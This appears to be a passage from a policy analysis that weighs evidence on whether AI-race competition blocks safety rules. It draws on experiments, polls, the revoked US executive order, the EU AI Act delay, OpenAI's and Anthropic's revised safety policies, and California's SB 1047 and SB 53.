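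The findings that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers did after their registered predictions had failed. In the main regression, which covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient is about 0.61, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time. The effect is weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. That regression gives a coefficient of 0.28 and a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

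The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but this result is not significant if the regression omits the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler regression that averages over these situations also finds slightly more Unsafe play among leaders, but the difference is not significant.

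The rules may also have encouraged trailing players to play Unsafe. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra points for Unsafe play at no risk. Real AI developers can have accidents even when they are behind.

A more basic limit is that Fernández Domingos and Han never varied competition. Every player had one rival and the same prize to win, and only the risk changed. Nobody played alone or for a prize that both players would share whatever happened, so the experiment cannot show how many of the Unsafe choices competition caused. They acknowledge that they held competition constant, yet they recommend that policy focus on reducing competitive pressure, which may be good advice but doesn't follow from this design.

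The players also could not adopt rules. Two players who both wanted to slow down had no way to agree on a fine for Unsafe moves or appoint someone to enforce it. The experiment is therefore fairly weak evidence about whether rivalry makes developers careless, and it does not show whether rivalry stops anyone from making rules.

A modified version of the game could test that. Each pair would vote before the race on whether to fine Unsafe moves, and the researchers would randomly assign some pairs a winner-takes-all prize and others an evenly split prize. At a maximum risk of 60%, both players should want a fine large enough to stop Unsafe play, since each would get 59 points instead of 27. The researchers could then add a third player who was not subject to the fine, to represent a foreign competitor. A fall in support for the fine when the outsider joined would be direct laboratory evidence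 for the claim.

### What gets a legislator's attention

The best-known experiment on lawmakers and AI took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. The messages contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, only background on the think tank. Each message also presented AI as an issue of either technological competition or ethics.

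The competition story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, while the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether anyone clicked a link to further material, registered for a webinar for legislators that December, or attended it.

Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control group, and expert information by 28%. Messages about competition and ethics did equally well. A later account, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), adds that this was true regardless of political party. Legislators were more likely to respond if their state had not yet passed an AI law or if their legislature was well resourced.

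Among state legislators in 2021, the message about China did not attract more interest than the one about a wrongful arrest. It might have been expected to if talk of a race crowded out other concerns about AI, as Crenson thought talk of development crowded out concern about air pollution. But each office saw only one kind of message, so the experiment could not detect whether hearing about China makes a legislator less receptive to a story about harm. State legislators also have less reason than members of Congress to feel responsible for competition with China.

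Clicking on a link also doesn't show that a legislator supports a rule. The emails didn't ask anyone to take a position, and a legislator who wants to defeat an AI bill has as much reason to attend a webinar as the bill's sponsor. Some of the clicks may have come from staff.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that changing legislators' positions is harder than getting their attention. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four field experiments in which three lobbyists gave policy expertise to members of two state legislatures. The researchers found no evidence that this changed the legislators' public positions. The same information did have an effect when a legislative staffer provided it. If AI policy works the same way, legislators may find the race argument more persuasive from a trusted aide than from a company's lobbyist. These experiments tested only the effect of information, though,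 and lobbyists have other means of influence, such as warning that a company will leave the state.

A later study of state legislators and AI, Schiff's *How new issues become polarized*, combines a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states with case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It examines how a policy area that looked bipartisan might become partisan. The study was not an experiment, so it cannot isolate how a message about China affects a legislator's vote.

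### Does the race argument change minds?

A researcher could test the race argument on the public by showing it to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone about the same safety rule. The difference in support between the two halves would be the argument's effect.

An early survey experiment used a fairly similar design. In June 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of Oxford University, surveyed 2,000 American adults. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that some respondents read a short news article in which a national security official argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, or a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity. A control group read no article.

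All of them then considered two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if that made an arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

The article arguing for staying ahead of China did little to change people's views. Only Musk's warning against racing had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%.

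Two features of the study weaken this result. Everyone, including the control group, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning and that both countries were investing billions of dollars. The control group had therefore already seen much of the race argument's premise, so the article had less to add. The questions were also about military spending and diplomacy, and someone who wants to outspend China on military AI might still want companies to test their chatbots.

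The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. If the four groups were equal, each had about 500 people. On a yes-or-no question where support is about two-thirds, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 9 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Having the same chance of detecting a 5-point drop would take nearly 1,500 people per group.

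A randomized experiment in China offers some evidence that rivalry can make people give up a protection. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* reports that reminding some internet users of the competition with America over AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, made them more willing to share personal data with private companies. The researchers think nationalism is the likely reason. However, a patriotic user might share data freely and still want the government to regulate what companies do with it.

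America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, reports that Americans favored caution less after considering the threat of China becoming the world leader. It asked the same people before and after whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. The second time, 33% chose the fastest development, which the group calls a 14% increase. If that means percentage points, the share rose from 19%. Because people heard only one argument between the two questions, they could fairly easily guess which way they were expected to move, and without a control group the survey can't show how many would have changed their answers anyway. About two-thirds did not choose the fastest development even after thinking about China.

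People also rarely hear the race argument without a reply. CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, reported a survey that presented both sides of a proposal to make AI programs pass a government test before they help make decisions on matters such as hiring, health care and welfare. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against the test convincing, including the argument that excessive caution would hurt innovation. But 77% to 84% found the arguments in favor convincing, and majorities of both parties supported regulation in the end. Many people evidently found an argument against a rule convincing and wanted the rule anyway, so a poll showing that most voters worry about China would be weak evidence that they oppose safety rules.

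### What the public would choose

Many Americans care about their country's lead in AI. When the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, while 22% said it was not too or not at all important. A separate survey of 2,000 people, which RAND summarizes in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, had a similar result. Respondents more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important.

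Most Americans also think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In a survey of 1,330 citizens by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 65% held this view, while 8% said the government had done too much. But someone who wants more regulation in general might still reject a particular rule if told that it would let China take the lead.

When the polling firm Change Research asked American voters to weigh AI regulation against the risk of the country losing its lead, they consistently chose regulation, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. This is the most relevant of the American polls because the question includes the loss that opponents of regulation warn about. However, it comes from a single firm, and respondents give up nothing by accepting a hypothetical loss.

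The wording of poll questions matters a great deal. In a June 2024 poll that TIME reported, 50% of voters preferred safety restrictions and aggressive testing, while 23% preferred building powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. But the cautious option included the United States using its advantage to prevent *any* country from building powerful AI, so respondents could choose it without accepting that China would get ahead. The poll's sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, campaigns for more cautious development.

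*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a March 2026 poll in which AI guardrails had more support than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. Comparing the popularity of two separate ideas does not show which one people would give up to get the other. The sponsor was the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members have their own reasons to want AI regulated.

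The most careful of these studies is a survey experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

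Respondents chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56% of the time and those that put innovation first roughly 44% of the time. This 12-percentage-point difference was about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. Respondents in China also chose safety more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

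Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety, which is evidence against the idea that living in a country racing for AI leadership makes people less interested in it. The Chinese result fits that idea better, but Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that the weaker preference in China and India reflects a wish for economic growth. Chinese respondents were also among the most supportive of regulating AI in general. With only seven countries, this pattern is suggestive at best.

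Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international regulation to national regulation, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The United States and China are the two countries whose agreement would matter most if each were holding back from adopting rules for fear of the other. Perhaps people in leading countries see less reason to share control, but the experiment didn't test why preferences differed.

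Lundgren and Tallberg did not mention a foreign rival in the trade-off between safety and innovation, and "innovation" may make some people think of China and others of better medicines. The experiment also made people choose between two ways of regulating, so it is evidence about which kind of rules they want rather than whether they would accept a particular burden. It covered workplace, police and military uses of AI, while the race argument is usually about rules on training and releasing frontier models.

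These studies can support the counterfactual that Lukes requires, which is one part of the case that competitive pressure blocks rules. They give reason to think the public would have chosen a rule, especially where respondents chose one after considering the possible loss of a lead. But they do not show what stopped the rule, since lobbying, a deadlocked Congress or a dispute over state powers could each produce the same gap between what voters want and what the law requires.

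A poll from 2026 is poor evidence of what people wanted in 2023. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a national survey from 2023 and found broad support for regulating AI, especially among people who saw greater risks. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly. If perceived risk drives demand for safety rules, a serious accident could quickly raise that demand without changing the pressure from rivals.

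Legislators may not take up a rule even when the public strongly wants it. Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used statistical models of the timing of public and official messages about AI and found that the public leads federal policymakers' attention to AI in general. But this influence appeared only when people discussed AI's economic side, not when they discussed ethics. People worried about safety may therefore have less influence over the agenda than you'd expect from their numbers, even without pressure from a rival.

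The polls make it less likely that officials reject safety rules because voters insist on winning the race, though officials may still believe that voters insist on it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Many legislators and their advisers belong to that group and could be mistaking their own circle's priorities for the public's. Researchers could test this by asking legislators to guess their constituents' answers to a question like Change Research's, then asking the constituents the same question.

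## AI safety rules and company commitments that were withdrawn or weakened

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the US government revoked its main order on AI safety, the European Union postponed a large part of its AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their own safety policies. Each of them changed a written obligation on a known date and gave reasons. These changes are the most visible evidence for the claim that competitive pressure blocks safety rules, but each has at least one other plausible explanation.

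### The American order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* describes it as a broad set of safety, security and civil rights requirements. Most of the order directed federal agencies, but it also required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government.

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, in a general order that also canceled many of Biden's other actions. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code, lists the AI order as item (ggg), which is the 59th item if the lettering runs from (a) to (z), then (aa) to (zz), then (aaa) onward. Trump therefore revoked at least 58 other measures with it, on subjects such as immigration and climate change, and few of them had anything to do with technological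 rivalry.

Three days later, Trump set out the official case about American leadership in *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He wrote that the right policies would secure the country's position as the global leader in AI, and that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "dominance" in AI (reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*) and gave officials 180 days to produce an action plan. It also told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend or revise it where necessary (*Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*, in the AI policy database AGORA).

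Summaries often merge Trump's two orders. The OECD (2026), for example, dates Executive Order 14179 to January 20 and credits it with revoking Biden's AI order. That makes the revocation look like one step in a plan to beat foreign rivals, when Trump had already revoked Biden's order three days earlier, in a list with others. The gap doesn't prove much, since his staff may have drafted his two orders together, but the list shows that he was undoing his predecessor's work in general.

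The change of government explains the revocation at least as well as rivalry with China does. Competition with China was about as strong on January 19 as on January 20, and Biden had signed his order while that competition was under way. Trump may have given it more weight than Biden did. But the complaint about ideological bias would apply even if America had no rival, which suggests that Trump would have revoked the order even if China had been far behind.

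Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order at once but kept another of Biden's AI orders for six months. That order, signed on January 14, 2025, was about building infrastructure for American economic competitiveness. Counsel Stack's notes show that Trump left it in place until July 23, when he revoked it in an order of his own. The delay suggests that he considered the content of the orders and was not simply revoking everything Biden had signed. But it doesn't show that competition was his reason, because a president who merely disliked regulation would have made the same choice.

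Abiri treats the revocation as a product of what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. As further evidence he quotes Vice President JD Vance, who told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In the same speech, Vance warned about authoritarian regimes stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda. But in the remarks Abiri quotes, Vance does not make the race argument that regulation at home lets those regimes get ahead.

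### The European postponement

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Some of the heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or helps with border control. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying those duties as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in May 2026. The amending law took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the old deadline for most high-risk systems.

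| Duty | Original start | Start under the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products, such as elevators and toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Labels on deepfakes and some AI-generated text | August 2, 2026 | Largely unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

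As of December 2026, the high-risk duties are still law, but no company has to meet them yet. The new bans have just begun to apply. The omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Negotiators restored a duty to register systems that their makers consider exempt from the high-risk category, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The omnibus therefore delayed some duties without repealing them and made other parts of the law stricter.

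The Commission's main stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and guidelines had to be ready first, so that companies would know how to comply. Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice president who presented the delay, gave this reason and said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. People outside the Commission agreed that the standards and guidelines weren't ready. Joerg Heidrich, a German IT lawyer, considered the original deadline practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

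The original proposal fits the practical explanation well. BDO Malta's *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* (2026) explains that the duties for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that the supporting tools were available, and those for products after twelve months, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. If the Commission had wanted only to spare European companies, it would have had little reason to propose a delay that could end early. The final law kept only the latest dates, so finishing the standards sooner no longer brings the duties forward. That fits the practical explanation less well, although fixed dates also give companies legal certainty, which Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists among the institutions' aims.

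Competitiveness was also an official reason. The Decoder reports that the stated goal of the May deal was to boost Europe's competitiveness while still protecting its citizens. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) connects the language of "burden reduction" around the omnibus with Mario Draghi's report on the European economy. Abiri notes that the Commission had already committed itself in April 2025 to making Europe a global leader in AI.

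But "competitiveness" in EU policy is a broader idea than competitive pressure. The omnibus reduces paperwork for companies with up to 750 employees, which a government might want to do even if no foreign company were ahead of them. Counting every official use of the word as evidence of a race would greatly overstate the role of competitive pressure.

The EU postponed the AI Act's rules on use but kept its separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. This choice is also odd if Europe was mainly worried about losing AI development to other countries, because a company that moved to Texas would still have to follow a rule on hiring software used in France. Fear for the European businesses that buy and adapt AI would explain the choice better than fear of losing frontier developers, of which Europe has few.

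Lobbying is another possible explanation. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites an analysis by two campaign groups, which found that business groups accounted for 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 and nongovernmental organizations for 16%. Companies would object to compliance costs even without foreign rivals, and meetings show access more than influence. TRT World, citing media reports, says Washington had also raised concerns. If so, part of the pressure was diplomatic.

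People disagree about how much the delay weakened the Act. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels only gained time. Soares reports a more serious effect, because the Act generally does not apply to systems already on the market when its duties start. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave the example of a hiring system launched before December 2, 2027, which may stay outside the Act indefinitely unless its maker substantially alters it. The 16-month delay could therefore exempt such a system permanently, and companies have a reason to launch their riskiest products before the duties start.

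### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The earlier version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, barred the release of any model that the company rated above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with a version that has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

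The "Marginal risk" section of the new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower the safeguards it requires for a type of High or Critical capability if another frontier developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the world would then already be more dangerous, so its own safeguards could do less to reduce the danger. It must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

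The clause did not lower any safeguards when OpenAI adopted it. It allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival behaves badly, but the last condition requires OpenAI to remain more careful than that rival. If two companies had such a clause and each slightly overestimated its own safeguards, each could lower its requirements in response to the other while believing it was still the more careful one.

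OpenAI also considers its rivals in ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, makes these judgments using a list of factors that includes the risk other companies' models already create. OpenAI does not attach the same conditions to this factor. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a release without OpenAI publicly announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

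The same update also removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks, a loosening that OpenAI did not attribute to competition. Fortune described this as turning mandatory tests for disinformation into a voluntary consideration. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions at the level of society.

OpenAI was still using the framework in May 2026, when it described the framework as the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company had just published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. Governments had been adding legal duties while OpenAI's own commitment had become more conditional.

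### Anthropic's revision

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which paired levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. In the version that took effect in May 2025, the company promised to pause training of comparable or more capable models if it could not yet meet the required security standard. It also promised to withdraw a model from use or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if temporary measures failed.

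A footnote in the same version already allowed an exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the exception applied in 2023 only to an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic broadened it in October 2024.

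Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards, including security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, are now recommendations to the industry. Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. It kept the safeguards it was already using and added duties, including a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

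According to Williams and Freund, the main change is in Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. An appendix lists these cases. If Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

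Anthropic attributes the revision to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also writes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was therefore responding to competition it expected, like the officials in earlier sections who hold back proposals because they expect objections.

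Anthropic (2026) gave a longer list of reasons when it announced the policy. It said its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its main example was biology, where models passed most of the quick tests but a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide, citing a RAND report that calls the highest level of security "currently not possible".

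Uncertain tests and unachievable security would be problems even for a company with no competitors. But under its old policy, Anthropic had to stop if it could not meet a standard and wait until it could. Waiting would have meant losing some revenue even without rivals, and with rivals Anthropic could also have lost its place at the frontier. Technical difficulty explains why Anthropic was likely to have to pause under the old policy, and competition helps to explain why it was unwilling to do so.

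Williams and Freund report another motive for the revision. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They are fairly sympathetic to the revision, partly because they had never thought a pause likely, but they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any transparency.

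The revision came during a dispute with the Defense Department. After Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the department cut its use of them and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, Axios reported. That shows how quickly a rival can replace a company that refuses business. But Anthropic did not mention the dispute when it announced the revision, and a rewrite of the 20-page policy was probably under way before the dispute escalated.

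Anthropic has since amended the policy four times. The April version makes explicit that the company may pause even when the policy does not require it, which Anthropic called a clarification. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it has not restored its promise to pause. The July version also narrows one safeguard by requiring Anthropic to share completely unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic attributes this change to confidentiality and the company's growth, and does not mention rivals.

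### What a clause about rivals is worth

These clauses are better evidence of motive than a speech about China, because someone speaking against a bill is trying to persuade others and can use the race argument whatever their real reason. OpenAI and Anthropic did not need a legislature's permission to change their policies, so they had less need for a pretext. They also had something to lose by mentioning rivals, because customers and regulators would learn that their safety standards depended partly on what other companies did.

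A company that writes such a clause also commits itself to something specific. OpenAI can invoke its section on marginal risk only if a rival has released a dangerous system, which outsiders could check, and not just because safeguards have become expensive. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead is harder to explain if cost was its only motive, since the safeguards would cost just as much then. However, Anthropic may give up little by making this promise, because it decides for itself whether it has a clear lead, and in a close race it may never have one.

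Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that PC Gamer repeated. That could easily give the impression that careless rivals had already forced the company to act. Anthropic's written policy is more careful on this point. But it is a public document by an interested party, and "collective action problem" sounds better than "too expensive", so the policy is weaker evidence of the company's motives than a leaked memo would be.

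Even perfect evidence of the companies' motives would be evidence about commitments, not about rules. Anthropic's board can change its policy in consultation with the trust, without legislative hearings or a vote. A commitment also restrains only the company that makes it, so the pressure that led Anthropic to drop a promise could lead it to support a rule that binds its rivals too.

In the 2025 footnote, Anthropic said that if it ever lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would also invest significantly in asking the US government to regulate. In its 2026 policy, it said that having third parties oversee all the relevant frontier developers is probably the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice. Williams and Freund replied that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should have been pushing harder for regulation, though they acknowledged that it appeared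 to be taking some steps in that direction.

Anthropic wrote in the announcement that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussions of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. This supports the claim that competitive pressure blocks safety rules, but Anthropic was explaining why it had weakened its own commitment and had a reason to stress how little help it had received. It also credited California, New York and the EU with starting to require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic described the lack of a rule as a cause of its weaker commitment, so citing that commitment to explain why the rule is missing would reverse cause and effect.

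### From reversals to missing rules

Governments and companies adopted all of these later-reversed obligations while rivalry was already strong. Biden signed his order when officials in both parties were worried about China, and the EU passed the AI Act while European companies trailed American ones. Anthropic published its policy during the rush that followed ChatGPT, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. The rivalry of 2023 and 2024 evidently did not prevent these adoptions. Rivalry may have grown since then, but a researcher would have to measure that separately, because using the reversals as proof would be circular.

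Much of what the EU and the two companies weakened was also not yet constraining anyone. The EU's high-risk duties had not started, Anthropic's strictest safeguards were for models it had not yet built, and OpenAI's clause depends on a future event. A distant obligation is easy to accept and becomes harder to keep as its date approaches. That would produce reversals like these even in an industry with a single company, so they are weaker evidence of competition than they seem. They also can't show why other rules were never adopted, since those rules may have faced different obstacles.

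The EU's high-risk duties are due to start in December 2027, which will better test the Commission's explanation that they were postponed because the standards were not ready. If the standards are ready by then and the duties start on time, that explanation will look right. If the standards are ready but the EU postpones the duties again, it will have failed, and competitiveness and lobbying will be the main explanations left.

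## AI safety bills that were introduced, and their fate

Failed bills are better evidence about rules that never pass than the rules that governments withdrew, because those had all passed once. Each failed bill has a text, a sponsor and a recorded outcome. Some recent AI bills are also near copies of one another, so a researcher can compare them much as Crenson compared Gary with East Chicago.

The five bills in the table cover developers of the largest AI models. Most of the bills define these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

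| Bill | Developers with the fullest duties | Main duties | Opponents or critics | Outcome and stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Those whose model cost over $100 million to train | Ability to shut a model down, safety protocol, yearly audits, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Eight Democratic members of Congress, among others | Vetoed, September 2024: wrong threshold, too little evidence |
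| SB 53, California | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Two trade groups opposed it; three more opposed it unless amended | Signed, September 2025: balances safety and innovation, Congress has not acted |
| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developers | Safety disclosures, incident reports, a new state oversight office | The US Commerce Department singled out New York's AI laws for scrutiny | Enacted |
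| HB 286, Utah | Those with at least $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as SB 53, plus child protection plans | The White House | Died in the House, March 2026: "unfixable" |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Published framework, audits, incident reports, independent verification | Unions, safety groups and state lawmakers, over its limits on state laws | In committee, under revision |

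### Two California bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both California bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom decided whether they became law. SB 1047 was the stricter of the two. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training a model, a developer had to have a way to shut it down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year, and a senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance.

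Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He also wanted any rule to rest on more empirical evidence.

Newsom did not mention China or any other foreign rival. He used the word "race" once, when he wrote that "we race to regulate" a young technology. He warned that the bill might curtail innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That may reflect a fear of losing them, but he didn't predict that any would leave. He also rejected the argument that states should not regulate risks to national security, which might have given him an easy reason to veto the bill. He wrote that a California-only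 approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. His main written reason for the veto was that size is the wrong test, but SB 53 also relies on size, so that reason can't fully explain the veto. The objection may still have been sincere, since SB 53 imposes lighter duties and a crude test therefore does less damage. A group of AI experts he convened after the veto had also given him a report, which partly met his demand for evidence.

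The bills differ more in what they require of developers. SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models or require audits. Unlike SB 1047, it also does not require developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The burden on large developers is therefore the most likely reason SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed. But Newsom could have worried about that burden because companies might leave, because American firms might fall behind, or simply because he thought it excessive.

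Newsom cited California's share of the world's top AI companies, 32 out of 50, both when he vetoed SB 1047 and when he signed SB 53. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) added that California had 15.7% of American AI job postings in 2024, against 8.8% in Texas, and presented the new law as a way to keep the state ahead. A researcher who counted each mention of California's lead as a sign of competitive pressure therefore could not explain why he rejected one bill and approved the other.

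California was the first state to enact a law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, even though it had the most to lose in the competition to host AI companies. An earlier version of the bill passed the state senate by 37 votes to 0. SB 53 is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that this competition keeps states from making safety rules.

### How SB 53 shrank

Competitive pressure might still have weakened the law without blocking it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to the bill "to address opposition concerns" after the committee first approved it 10–0. Some of the most important appear below.

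| Provision | Earlier version | September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue at which the full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models that a developer uses internally | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

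The amendments also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. If a thief copied a model's weights but nobody was hurt, the theft would not count as a "critical safety incident" of that kind. The new maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the full duties.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further, though the committee cautioned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported it. These positions show that industry was divided and that legislators made concessions to the opponents, but not that fear of rivals motivated the opposition.

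Some of the changes are better evidence of competitive pressure than others. The committee had added the original $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening startups, which is a concern about cost. Keeping assessments of internal models confidential is easier to connect to rivalry between companies, because competitors could learn from a public summary what a developer had built but not yet released. Hackers or foreign spies could also use that summary, so rivalry is not the only possible explanation. A lower penalty would appeal even to a company with no competitors.

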